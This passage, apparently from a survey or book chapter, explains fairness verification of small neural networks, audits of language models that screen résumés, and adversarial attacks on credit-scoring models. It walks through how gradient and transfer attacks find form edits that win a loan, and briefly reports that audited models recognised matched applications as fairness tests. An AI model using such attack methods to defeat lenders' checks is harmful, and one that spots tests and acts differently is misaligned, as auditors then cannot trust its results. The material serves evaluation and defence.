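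Tools also differ in when they stop searching. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, compared their verification tool with an earlier one, Fairify, on a credit network with nine hidden neurons. Fairify reported 194 discriminatory pairs and FairQuant reported 25,963. Fairify's count was lower because it divided the possible applicants into 201 regions and stopped at the first pair in each. The form allows 435 trillion different applicants, so neither count means much. Duplicates are another problem, which Nasiri (2025), in *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, associates with tools that don't look inside the model.

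The share of records that belong to a discriminatory pair is easier to interpret than a count, but it depends on which records the tester draws. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, measured this share first among real people and then among 100,000 random combinations of attributes.

| Data and protected attribute | Share of real records | Share of random combinations |
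|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS), age | 44.9% | 10.9% |
| Census income, age | 21.6% | 3.7% |
| German credit, age | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| German credit, sex | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| Bank marketing, age | 1.1% | 6.7% |

Estimates of the problem based on random combinations are about six times too low for census income and about six times too high for bank marketing. The first column is the relevant one for an applicant.

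Many random combinations of attributes don't describe any real person. A search that changes attributes one at a time can produce a 19-year-old applicant who has spent 30 years in their current job. Even the basic test can produce unrealistic records. The older census data list "husband" and "wife" as separate entries, so changing only a husband's sex creates a combination that is almost absent from the training data. Huang and colleagues require generated records to stay within each attribute's limits and have exactly one value per category, but a 19-year-old with 30 years of service passes both checks. A discriminatory pair of impossible people still proves that the model uses the protected attribute, but not that it would treat any real applicant differently.

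Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, try to focus the search where protected attributes matter most. In the census data, for example, age interacts strongly with marital status in a network's predictions but hardly at all with education. Their method, CausalFT, estimates a causal graph from the training data, assuming linear relationships. It then picks the unprotected attribute that the protected one affects most and that also influences the outcome. The search treats these two attributes as a unit and changes only the others. CausalFT works on top of existing search tools.

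Du and Chen tested 1,296 cases, which combined eight datasets, four kinds of model, six search tools and three fairness measures. CausalFT improved the underlying search tool in 93% of cases and added at most about 270 seconds. It did better than choosing the partner attribute by correlation in 64% of cases and about equally well in another 34%.

But CausalFT also loosens the definition of a discriminatory pair by letting the two people differ in marital status as well as age. Some of the improvement could come from this change. A lender could also answer that it rejected one of the two for being single, which may or may not be legitimate but is different from age discrimination.

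### From search to proof

If a search finds no discriminatory pair, it may have missed one. More searching can't rule out such pairs unless it covers every possible applicant. A proof can rule them out without checking applicants one at a time.

Kim, Wang and Wang explain the idea with a tiny network for hiring. It takes an interview score s from 1 to 5, years of experience e from 0 to 5, and sex m, which is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. Two hidden neurons each compute a weighted sum and replace negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU:

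h₁ = max(0, 2s + 1.2e + 0.5m)

h₂ = max(0, −0.2s + 0.4e + 0.7m)

output = 0.2 × h₁ − h₂

The company hires anyone whose output is above zero. A woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience has h₁ = 5.6 and h₂ = 1.0, so her output is 0.12 and she gets the job. A man with the same score and experience has h₁ = 6.1 and h₂ = 1.7, so his output is −0.48 and the company rejects him.

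There are only 30 such pairs, so anyone can check them all. Six are discriminatory, and in each the woman gets the job and the man doesn't. When there are trillions of applicants, verification tools work with whole ranges of inputs instead of individual pairs.

For women, h₁ lies between 2 and 16. The sum inside h₂ lies between −1 and 1.8, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.8. The output is therefore at least 0.2 × 2 − 1.8 = −1.4 and at most 0.2 × 16 − 0 = 3.2. The same steps give a range of −2.0 to 3.3 for men. Both ranges include zero, so they don't yet rule out different treatment of similar people.

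The tool then splits the applicants and computes the ranges again. For women with interview scores of 4 or 5, the range is 0.4 to 3.2, so the company hires all of them. For men with the same scores, the range is −0.2 to 3.3, which doesn't establish whether the company hires them all, although it does. The bound of −0.2 is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires no experience, with the highest h₂, which requires five years of experience, and no man can have both.

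FairQuant avoids this by carrying formulas through the network instead of plain numbers, so it keeps track of how both neurons depend on experience. Its lower bound for these men is 1.0, which certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. A further split certifies the six pairs with an interview score of 3. The remaining 12 pairs include the six discriminatory ones.

Fairify takes another route and gives the problem to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of conditions or proves that none exist. The conditions describe two copies of the network with the same s and e, one with m = 0 and the other with m = 1, and require opposite decisions. Every ReLU splits the problem into two cases, because its sum is either positive or not. When h₂ is positive in both copies, the man's output is exactly 0.6 lower than the woman's, so the solver needs values that satisfy

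0 < 0.6s − 0.16e ≤ 0.6

The values s = 1 and e = 3 give 0.12, and the solver has found the same pair as before. If no case had a solution, that would prove the network has no discriminatory pairs.

Here h₁ is always positive, which leaves at most four cases. Two copies of a network with 100 hidden neurons have up to 2²⁰⁰ cases. Solvers can skip most of them, but running times still grow very quickly. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes how researchers therefore use heuristic searches for large models and exact methods for models small enough to certify. For models made of decision trees, *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) builds a similar formula in which each solution corresponds to one violating pair.

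### Concolic testing

Some tools combine search and proof. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) uses a solver to either certify a network or find a first discriminatory pair. If the solver finds a pair, the tool searches randomly around it to see how severe the discrimination gets.

Huang and colleagues use concolic testing, a software engineering technique that combines concrete runs with symbolic reasoning. The tool runs a real record through the network and expresses as formulas which neurons were on or off. It then reverses one of these conditions and uses a solver to find a record that meets the new set of conditions. Each new record produces a pattern of on and off neurons that no earlier record produced.

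In the hiring network, h₂ is zero for both a man and a woman with an interview score (s) of 5 and no experience (e = 0). Requiring h₂ to be nonzero for the man could give s = 5 and e = 1, and the company still hires both. Requiring it to be nonzero for the woman as well could give s = 1 and e = 3, which is a discriminatory pair.

Their simpler version starts from one real record at a time and changes only its protected attribute. It found discriminatory pairs in 23 of the 25 networks, while Fairify found them in 19. Fairify was limited to 30 minutes per network, but the concolic tool's recorded time reached ten hours on one of the networks where it found a pair. Fairify also found a pair in one network where the concolic tool did not.

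Another of their experiments shows that a low share of discriminatory records does not rule out discriminatory pairs. Developers often retrain a network using the pairs found by tools such as ADF. On one income network, retraining cut the share of discriminatory records in random samples from 9.3% to between 1.0% and 2.6%, depending on the method, but the concolic search still found a discriminatory pair in every retrained version.

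If the tool works through every possible route and finds no pair, it has proved that none exists. To test this, Huang and colleagues took five credit networks and set all the weights attached to age to zero, so that age could not affect the result. Within the limit of 1,800 seconds, the tool proved two of them fair, one with nine hidden neurons and one with ten, and left three undecided. The nine-neuron network took 1,798 seconds. A person looking at the weights would see at once that age has no effect in any of the five, but the tool has to establish this by working through the routes.

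### One person's neighbourhood or every pair

A robustness certificate for Ana would cover only applications similar to hers. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is about global certificates, which cover every pair of similar inputs.

To get the global guarantee, the tool has to compare two runs of the network. A tester can't get it by enlarging Ana's neighbourhood until it includes everybody. As Kim and colleagues point out, the tool would then have to prove that all applicants get the same decision, which is false for any useful model.

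Fukuda and colleagues build on methods that do this by tracking the difference between the two runs from layer to layer. In the hiring network, changing a woman to a man adds 0.5 to the first sum and 0.7 to the second. The first neuron is always on, so h₁ rises by 0.5. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so h₂ rises by between 0 and 0.7. The output therefore changes by at least 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.6 and at most 0.2 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.1.

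This certificate covers all 30 pairs at once. Subtracting FairQuant's separate output ranges for women and men would show only that the change lies between −3.4 and 2.6. The tighter result also limits where discrimination can occur, because any woman with an output above 0.6 has a male counterpart whom the company also hires.

In larger networks even these bounds are loose, so a tool may report a pair that breaks no rule. Running the pair through the network shows that the report is false. Fukuda and colleagues then split the problem according to whether the difference at a chosen neuron is positive or negative, and repeat the process. On a set of 817 problems, their method, SABRE, solved more than earlier methods did. The problems came from aircraft collision avoidance and image recognition, and none concerned applicants.

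A decision cut-off can rule out a global guarantee that similar people get the same decision. Ma and colleagues also tested looser rules, under which two people of different sexes count as similar if their weekly working hours differ by no more than one. By the small-steps argument from the theory section, a model whose decisions depend on working hours cannot satisfy this rule for everybody, only around selected people.

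### How far the proofs reach

The first guarantees for neural networks were local or covered very small models. Ruoss and colleagues (2020) trained a network to give similar people similar internal representations, then trained a classifier to be robust around each representation. Certifying the classifier's robustness around a person's representation therefore also certified individual fairness for that person. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, note that such guarantees hold only within a small distance of a given record. Libra, also from 2020, covered the whole input space but took several hours for 20 hidden neurons, according to Kim and colleagues. Benussi and colleagues (2022) certified a global version of individual fairness that allows small differences in unprotected attributes.

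Fairify (2023) tries to determine whether a network treats any two similar people differently. It divides the possible applicants into regions, removes neurons that make no difference and passes each region to a solver. It found such pairs in 19 of the 25 networks it tested and could not decide the other six, so it proved no network fair.

FairQuant, which came a year later, also reports the share of possible applicants it can certify. Kim and colleagues ran both tools on the same 25 networks and on seven new ones with between 24 and 10,000 hidden neurons, with a limit of 30 minutes. FairQuant found a discriminatory pair in each of the 32 networks and never took longer than about eight minutes. The table shows some of the results, including the share of possible applicants each tool left undecided.

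| Network | Hidden neurons | Fairify: time | Fairify: undecided | FairQuant: time | FairQuant: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, GC-3 | 9 | 8 min | 97.0% | 7 s | 41.6% |
| Credit, GC-5 | 124 | 30 min | 100% | 1 s | 0.2% |
| Bank, BM-4 | 300 | 35 min | 96.2% | 71 s | 13.0% |
| Income, AC-5 | 128 | 33 min | 100% | 4 min | 80.9% |
| Reoffending, compas-7 | 10,000 | Out of memory | 100% | 101 s | 0% |

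The number of neurons explains little of how much FairQuant could resolve. It resolved everything for the network with 10,000 neurons but left 41.6% undecided for the one with nine. The 10,000-neuron result is partly due to the reoffending data having only six attributes. In all seven networks for these data, each discriminatory pair accounts for 0.16% of the total, which suggests that there are only about 625 possible pairs, few enough for a computer to try them all. The income data have 13 attributes, and there FairQuant left up to 81% undecided.

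The share of inputs that FairQuant leaves undecided can include people who are treated fairly. FairQuant stops splitting a region once it has halved the input space 20 times, or sooner if it finds a discriminatory pair there, and counts the whole region as undecided. More splitting would resolve more of it. FairQuant's shares also give every possible combination of attributes the same weight, so an 80% certified share could cover nearly all real applicants or leave out most of them.

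Since a finished network is hard to certify and usually turns out to have discriminatory pairs, some recent work changes the network. Zhang and Sun start with random weights so small that a verifier can easily prove the network fair, though it can't yet make useful predictions. They then train it with updates that provably preserve fairness, using a survey technique that masks sensitive answers with random noise. The finished network needs no further verification. The guarantee covers only pairs that differ in the protected attributes, so the network can still discriminate through postcodes and other surrogates.

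Ma and colleagues repair an existing network around 100 people from its training data. They compute bounds for everybody similar to each person, train the earlier layers to narrow those bounds, and then solve for the smallest change to the last layer that keeps each person's whole range on one side of the cut-off. Across nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, the repair reduced the average share of the 100 people who had somebody similar with a different decision from 9.2% to zero. The best competing method, which offers no proof, reduced it to 2.8%. The repair took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

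The proof covers those 100 people and everyone the chosen rule counts as similar to them. Measurements across all the records, which are not a proof, showed that the repaired networks still left 0.4% of these real records in discriminatory pairs, down from 10.6% before the repair.

### When a certificate expires

A certificate applies to one set of weights. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, looked for small changes to the outcomes recorded in the training data that would reverse a chosen person's prediction after retraining. Their method can start from people who pass the basic test, meaning their prediction stays the same when their protected attribute changes. It found ways to reverse the prediction even for some people far from the cut-off. The lender could prove that Ana's sex makes no difference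 to today's decision, but a few mislabelled loans in the next training set could still lead the retrained model to reject Ana's application.

Most of these proofs also assume exact arithmetic. In the hiring network, a man with an interview score of 1 and no experience has an output of exactly zero, so the company rejects him. A woman with the same score and experience has an output of 0.4 and gets the job. On a computer, a tiny rounding error could push his output above zero and remove the discriminatory pair. In another network, a similar error could create one. Huang and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to the network as the solver represents it.

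A lender that relies on a certificate must therefore rerun the verification after every update, including compression to an 8-bit format. FairQuant is fast enough to make this practical for small networks.

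## Audits of language models that judge applicants

The proofs in the previous section work for small networks with a fixed list of inputs. A large language model has billions of weights and reads free text, so auditors have to rely on testing. They change something in a résumé and see whether the model's answer changes.

To screen an applicant, the employer's software combines a job description, the résumé and an instruction into one text, called a prompt, and the model generates an answer. Depending on the instruction, the answer may be a yes or no, a score, or a ranking of several applicants. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the model uses in generating the answer. Even at temperature zero, which is supposed to remove this randomness, repeated requests can return different answers, and hardware effects can add to the variation.

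### When two résumés count as the same

Résumés often have no entry for sex that a tester could change. Readers infer sex or ethnic origin from a first name, a pronoun or membership of a society. The same work history can also be worded, ordered or laid out differently.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, base their definition on the job. They divide everything a résumé can contain into attributes that matter for the job and attributes that don't. If R(c) is the set of relevant attributes of candidate c, a valid screener follows two rules:

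if R(c) = R(c′), treat c and c′ as equally qualified

if R(c) contains all of R(c′) and something more, prefer c

Under these rules, changing an applicant's name or rewording the application must make no difference, and adding a qualification must count in the applicant's favour. The rules don't cover many real comparisons, such as one between an applicant who knows SQL and another who knows Docker.

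Deciding what is relevant also requires judgement. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) kept work history, education and skills identical across versions of a résumé but varied some of the descriptions. In its example, the female version describes a "people manager" and the male version a "technical lead". An employer looking for a technical lead could defend treating the two versions differently.

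Matching can also fail by accident. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reworded their instruction to see whether the results would hold, but their schedule had attached Black-associated names to weaker applications. Those applications averaged 2.96 on a five-point scale under the original wording, against 3.39 for the applications with White-associated names. As a result, Black-associated names appeared to lower scores by 0.32 points under the new wording. The difference shrank to 0.01 points when they compared the names on the same applications.

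### From employers to models

The matched-résumé design comes from field experiments on human employers. Researchers answer real job advertisements with invented applications that differ in a signal of identity, and count the replies. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Kline and colleagues (2022) with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

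Experiments on employers usually compare averages over many applications, because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice. A model can read each version in a separate request with no record of the others, so an auditor can submit one résumé under a dozen identities and see how the answer changes for that applicant. The auditor can then measure stability for individuals as well as differences between groups.

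### What a yes or no can hide

The form of the question affects what an audit can detect. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested this in November 2026 with 14 jobs in India, from backend engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. For each job, they generated a résumé with exactly the required qualifications. They made seven weaker versions by removing one, two or three of those qualifications, and seven stronger versions by adding preferred qualifications, for a total of 210 résumés. Four models with downloadable weights judged each résumé 20 times at a temperature of zero.

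The table shows how many of the 14 jobs had a worse average answer when required qualifications were missing from the résumé. For yes-or-no answers, "worse" means that the model shortlisted the résumé less often.

| Model | Yes/no, one missing | Yes/no, three missing | Score 0–100, one missing | Score 0–100, three missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
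| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 14 |

For the backend engineer, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lacked three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when it had three preferred ones, but the model shortlisted every version every time. Roy and colleagues also looked for the cut-off score that best reproduced each model's yes-or-no answers. The cut-off was 53 for MiniMax and 73 for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. MiniMax's fall to 59.5 would therefore not change its decision. A score of 60 would usually correspond to a yes from MiniMax and a no from the other two, so an employer that switches models can't keep its old cut-off.

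The table makes the results look slightly better than they are because it counts any fall in the average score, however small. A model that scored at random would show a fall for about half the jobs, so 11 out of 14 is modest evidence of sensitivity, while 14 out of 14 is strong evidence. A finer scale wasn't always more sensitive. With one qualification missing, DeepSeek's average score fell for 13 jobs on a scale of 1 to 5 but for only 11 on a scale of 0 to 100. The edits were also debatable. When 15 experts compared pairs of résumés, about 80% of their 186 judgements agreed with the intended order.

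When a model compares applicants, the order in which they appear is another irrelevant influence. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, 58% more often for Nemotron. When it came first, Nemotron and DeepSeek picked it less than half the time. The models could also declare a tie, so this figure alone doesn't prove Roy and colleagues' conclusion that the weaker résumé then won more often. When the models ranked four résumés, the strongest did best when it appeared last.

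Vohra and Ravikiran found the opposite with other models and another prompt. When the models ranked four applicants, the one listed first gained 0.11 of a position on average. An employer therefore can't correct for order by assuming that it always favors the same place in the list. Averaging over every order would work, but even four applicants have 24 possible orders. Scoring applicants one at a time avoids the order effect.

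### A gap in estimated salaries

The other November 2026 audit, by Keita and colleagues, used 2,484 public résumés. Each résumé had 12 versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and a clause about affiliations and languages, as well as in the descriptions already mentioned. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) processed every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. They estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation. They didn't make shortlisting decisions, so the audit can't show whether any applicant would have lost an interview.

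When instructed to consider the entire profile, every model gave the male versions a higher average salary in both roles. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the average for the female versions. Differences between racial and ethnic groups varied much more from model to model.

To find out how much of the gender gap came from the descriptions, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and mixed the cues, so that some had a man's name with the female-coded descriptions and others had a woman's name with the male-coded ones. They tested four models because GPT-3.5 was no longer available. The table shows the effect on estimated salary in the ordinary recruiter role.

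| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +3.7% |

In the senior expert role, the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect only on Llama, while the descriptions affected all four models. The overall gap therefore overstates the effect of gender alone, because part of it comes from words such as "decisive", which an employer might consider relevant.

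The role assigned to the model often affected its salary estimates more than the applicant's gender did. Changing the role from ordinary recruiter to senior expert shifted the average estimate by 3.6% to 9.4% for four of the five models, raising it for three and lowering it for Mistral. Some technical settings also differed between the runs, so the role may not explain the whole shift. Still, an employer's choice of wording can change an applicant's estimate by several thousand dollars.

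### Repeated runs, irrelevant edits and group gaps

Audits often mix three measurements. Repeating the same request shows how much the answers vary by chance. Changing a name or another irrelevant detail shows how often a particular applicant's result changes. Averaging these changes over many applicants shows whether they systematically favour one group.

Suppose a model judges 1,000 résumés, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's.

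| | Woman's version shortlisted | Woman's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Man's version shortlisted | 200 | 100 |
| Man's version rejected | 100 | 600 |

The decision differs for 200 of the 1,000 résumés, so the flip rate is 20%. But the model shortlists 300 résumés under each kind of name, so there is no group gap. If m is the share of résumés for which only the man's version succeeds, and w the share for which only the woman's does, then

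flip rate = m + w

group gap = m − w

A group gap therefore can't be larger than the flip rate, but a high flip rate can occur without a gap. An audit that reports only averages would clear this model, even though one applicant in five would get a different answer under another name.

Some of those flips might have happened without any change of name. Suppose the model shortlists an applicant with probability p under one name and q under the other, independently on each request. Two requests with different names disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two requests with the same name disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the same-name figures from the different-name figure leaves

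disagreement due to the name = (p − q)²

If repeated requests under an unchanged name disagree on 16% of résumés, only four percentage points of the 20% flip rate are due to the name. This difference is the average squared shift in an applicant's chances, so it corresponds to a typical shift of 20 percentage points (0.2² = 0.04). A flip rate only slightly above the repeat rate can therefore mean that the name has a large effect on individual applicants.

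Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) removed signs of identity from résumés in 500 pairings of a candidate with a job, then added phrases such as "Arab female software engineer". They counted a flip when the decision differed from the one for the neutral version. The flip rate was 9.1% for Claude 4 and 37.0% for the smallest Llama model, which had one billion parameters. *HALF*, their paper, does not report repeat rates. Both models are now dated, so the flip rates are useful mainly for comparison.

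Flip rates also depend on how many candidates a model accepts. A model that accepted candidates at random with probability a would have a flip rate of 2a(1 − a). Claude 4 accepted 26.3% of the neutral résumés and the Llama model 47.8%, so random decisions at those rates would give flip rates of 39% and 50%. Claude 4's actual flip rate was about a quarter of its random figure, and the Llama model's was about three quarters. The Llama model may have been erratic, with the identity phrases contributing little. To find out, an auditor would have to submit the neutral résumé repeatedly and also test a version with a harmless phrase of similar length added.

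How often a model gives the same answer to the same input varies widely between models and tasks. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash score each of 172,800 pairings of a freelancer with a project three times. The score varied for only 2.48% of the pairings, and never by more than one point on a ten-point scale.

Lists of suggested jobs are much less stable. Keita and colleagues sent GPT-4o-mini identical prompts twice and compared the top five job titles. The overlap, measured as shared titles divided by all distinct titles, averaged 0.517, or between three and four shared titles out of five. The overlap between male and female versions was 0.527. Without the repeated prompts, an auditor might have blamed gender for differences no larger than those between identical prompts. This check covered only eight résumés and one model.

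A systematic gap is a poor guide to how a model will treat any one applicant. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the average salary gap was $899, or 0.30 times the standard deviation of the gaps for individual résumés, so that standard deviation was about $3,000. If the individual gaps follow a bell curve, the female version got the higher estimate for about 38% of résumés.

Of these studies, Vohra and Ravikiran's audit tested for group gaps most carefully. They made 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. Each application appeared under names associated with different genders and ethnic groups. None of the 36 group comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall. They shortlisted applicants with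 Black-associated names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with White-associated names, a difference whose margin of error included zero.

They added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to check whether their method could find a gap. The method reliably recovered disparities of 0.25 and 0.50 but not 0.05 and 0.10, so it could have missed small ranking gaps.

The models always ranked four applications equally when the only difference was the name, a hobby or the neighbourhood. This is limited evidence of stability, because nearly identical texts are easy to rank equally and real applicants don't arrive in matched sets. When asked what the request was for, the models also identified most of these sets as fairness tests. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on sets of applications of different quality, which the models seldom identified as tests.

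Castleman and colleagues tested mostly older models and found larger gaps when they prohibited ties. When forced to choose between equally qualified candidates, several models chose Black and female candidates more often and White men least often, although GPT-5 was close to even. Permitting ties can hide such a preference, but it can also keep the preference from affecting anyone if the employer treats tied candidates equally.

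### Can a model pass by not paying attention?

As the lender example showed, a model that approves everyone is perfectly stable. Nemotron's yes-or-no answers came close to this. They didn't change for any job when one or two required qualifications were missing, so it would not be reassuring if they also stayed the same when the surname changed. This resembles the excess invariance of the digit classifiers in the theory section.

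Castleman and colleagues test for this with pairs in which one candidate is better by construction. They collected 186 job advertisements, generated a résumé that met the requirements of each, then added or removed up to three qualifications. They asked nine models to pick the better candidate or decline to choose. They also created equally qualified pairs by rewording one résumé and adding different signals of race and gender. For these pairs, the correct response was to decline. The table shows results for six of the models on software engineering jobs.

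| Model | Declined to choose between equals | Picked the better candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 74% |

Llama 3.3 70B does as well as Claude Sonnet 4 in the middle column, but it also declined to choose in many cases where one candidate was clearly better. Across all the jobs, when the candidates differed by a single qualification, it picked the better one in only 44% to 50% of pairs, depending on which model wrote the résumés. On real résumés that the researchers edited in the same way, Llama declined to choose between equally qualified candidates 98% of the time and picked the better candidate 43% of the time.

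The objection therefore holds against any audit that reports only stability. It doesn't show that a model must ignore the content of applications to be stable, since the three strongest models in the table did well on both tests. Nor does it easily explain Vohra and Ravikiran's results, since their models rejected nearly half of the hiring applications and never ranked all four applicants as equal when the applications differed in quality.

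An auditor can also measure the effects of relevant and irrelevant résumé changes on the same scale. For the mid-level backend engineer job, Roy and colleagues estimate that removing the evidence of SQL and database skills lowered GPT-OSS's score by about 20 points. They also tried 80 names on each résumé, comparing surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes with other surnames, and found no significant group difference. For the mid-level IT job, however, GPT-OSS gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 each on the complete résumé, but 55 and 78 respectively when two qualifications were missing.

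That 23-point difference is larger than the estimated penalty for lacking a required skill. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction, so such differences can cancel out in a group average. But Roy and colleagues picked out these examples after seeing the results, so the examples don't show how common such differences are. Repeating each request would show how much of the 23 points was due to the surname.

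Their separate test with American names did find group differences. Nemotron had 29 significant comparisons between groups, and the other three models had none. On one surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic male names and 85 with South Asian female names. That difference would change a yes-or-no decision only for applicants near the cut-off.

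## Attack experiments on models that score people

To test adversarial robustness on applicant data, researchers search for the most damaging edit that an applicant could make, and then measure how often the model is still right. They do this because an attacker would pick whatever change is most likely to win approval. An auditor, by contrast, changes a detail that should make no difference, such as the name on a résumé, and records what the model does.

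### What an applicant can edit

The search needs a threat model, starting with the entries an applicant can change. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a set of robustness tests for financial models, assumes that a borrower can influence the stated income and the loan's purpose, amount and term, but not credit bureau records or figures the lender computes internally. Carl, who doctored his form in the lender example, might also worry about getting caught. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) describes a bank customer who puts false information in the fields that matter least to a human checker.

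Testers often assume that the attacker knows the model's weights, but an attacker may not need them. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked nine models trained on loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. They then tested the applications altered to fool one model on the other eight. A random forest flagged 64.6% of defaulters on unaltered applications and 27.5% when they attacked it directly. Given applications altered to fool a neural network, it flagged only 6.5%. An attacker could therefore train a substitute model on public loan records and practise on that. The direct attack also made the random forest look much more robust than it was, so a failed attack is weak evidence of safety.

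### How a gradient attack finds an edit

Suppose the lender's model uses only income and card debt, both in thousands of dollars:

logit = 0.04 × income − 0.10 × debt − 0.35

Carl earns $50,000 and owes $8,000, which gives a logit of 0.85 and a score of 0.70. An attacker can see from the slopes that a higher income and a lower debt would raise the score. If the threat model allows a change of up to $5,000 in each, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes both by the full $5,000. With an income of $55,000 and a debt of $3,000, the logit is 1.55 and the score is 0.82, so Carl gets the loan. FGSM also inspired the search for discriminatory pairs.

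Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps, recomputing the slopes after each one and moving any entry that passes the limit back to it. In this model the slopes never change sign, so PGD produces the same form as FGSM. In a neural network the signs can change between steps, so PGD may find a more damaging edit.

DeepFool, another gradient attack, searches for the smallest edit that changes the decision. Here it would add about $1,850 to the income and subtract $4,620 from the debt, just enough to reach the cut-off of 0.80.

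The usual defence is adversarial training. The developer runs an attack during training, keeps the correct label on each altered application, and fits the model to these as well. In its full form, this means choosing the weights that minimise

average over applicants of [largest error over all allowed edits]

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, regard this as the only reliable family of defences, because others have failed once attackers adapted to them.

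### Why limits made for images fail on tables

In image research, the limit on an attack is usually a small distance, chosen so that people won't notice the change. That makes little sense for a form. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, ask whether anyone would notice a payment of $201 instead of $200, or an iPhone in place of an Android phone. They would limit the attacker's spending instead. An attack is worth making if

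gain − cost ≥ the smallest profit the attacker will accept

If a forged payslip costs Carl $300, he won't use it to get a loan that is worth $200 to him, but he might for one worth $2,000. A defence that treats every attack as equally important can be weaker against the profitable ones. The lender has to estimate what each attack would cost the applicant, but the estimate only needs to be no higher than the true cost.

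Entries on a form also have to agree with one another. Carl's real debt is 16% of his income. If he changes both figures as above, the ratio becomes 5.5%, and a form that still says 16% contradicts itself. Loan payments follow a fixed formula too, where r is the monthly interest rate and t the number of months:

instalment = amount × r × (1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1)

A $12,000 loan at 1% interest a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of about $399. An attack designed for images might lower the instalment to $350 without changing any other field, and the lender's software could reject the form for this inconsistency before the model scored it.

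To test how much this matters, Zeng and colleagues ran three versions of a gradient attack on neural networks. The first enforced no rules during the attack and checked validity afterwards. The second enforced the main rules after every step. The third did the same and also limited the attacker to editable fields. The table shows the average number of valid records whose prediction changed.

| Data | Rules checked afterwards | Rules enforced during attack | Rules enforced, editable fields only |
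|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Online payments | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Simulated card payments | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

An attacker who follows a lender's form rules from the start can change thousands of the model's predictions. A lender that instead tested an attack that ignores those rules, using edits of the same size, and found fewer than four successes after filtering out invalid forms would think its model was safe. That low count mostly reflects how rarely the attack produces valid forms.

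For loans, confining the attacker to editable fields raised the number of successful attacks. About 2,830 predictions changed with or without this restriction, but 27% of those changes broke some other rule when the attack could alter every field. For online payments, the same restriction removed nearly all the successful attacks because the models relied on information that the attacker couldn't edit. The counts include changes in both directions, although no applicant would falsify a form to turn an approval into a rejection.

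Silva, Maia and colleagues reported a similar result for network traffic, rather than data about people, in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (November 2026). An attack designed for images changed 81.8% of a model's predictions, but it put numbers as high as 247,739 in fields that can only hold 0 or 1. The rate fell to 0.12% after an adjustment for unrealistic records. An attack designed for tabular data changed 89.2% of predictions with realistic records.

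Silva and colleagues also combine their measurements into a robustness score from 0 to 100. The model scored 65 when they averaged over the attacks suited to tabular data, including one that never changed a prediction, and 13 against the strongest of these attacks. The lower score is the better measure of robustness because an attacker needs only one method that works.

A model's ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of how well it withstands these attacks. Simonetto and colleagues attacked five kinds of neural network using Lending Club data. Their attacks obeyed the rules relating the fields to one another and did not change the fields that Lending Club controls. The figures are the percentages of defaulters that each network flagged.

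| Network | Unaltered | Under attack | Under attack, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
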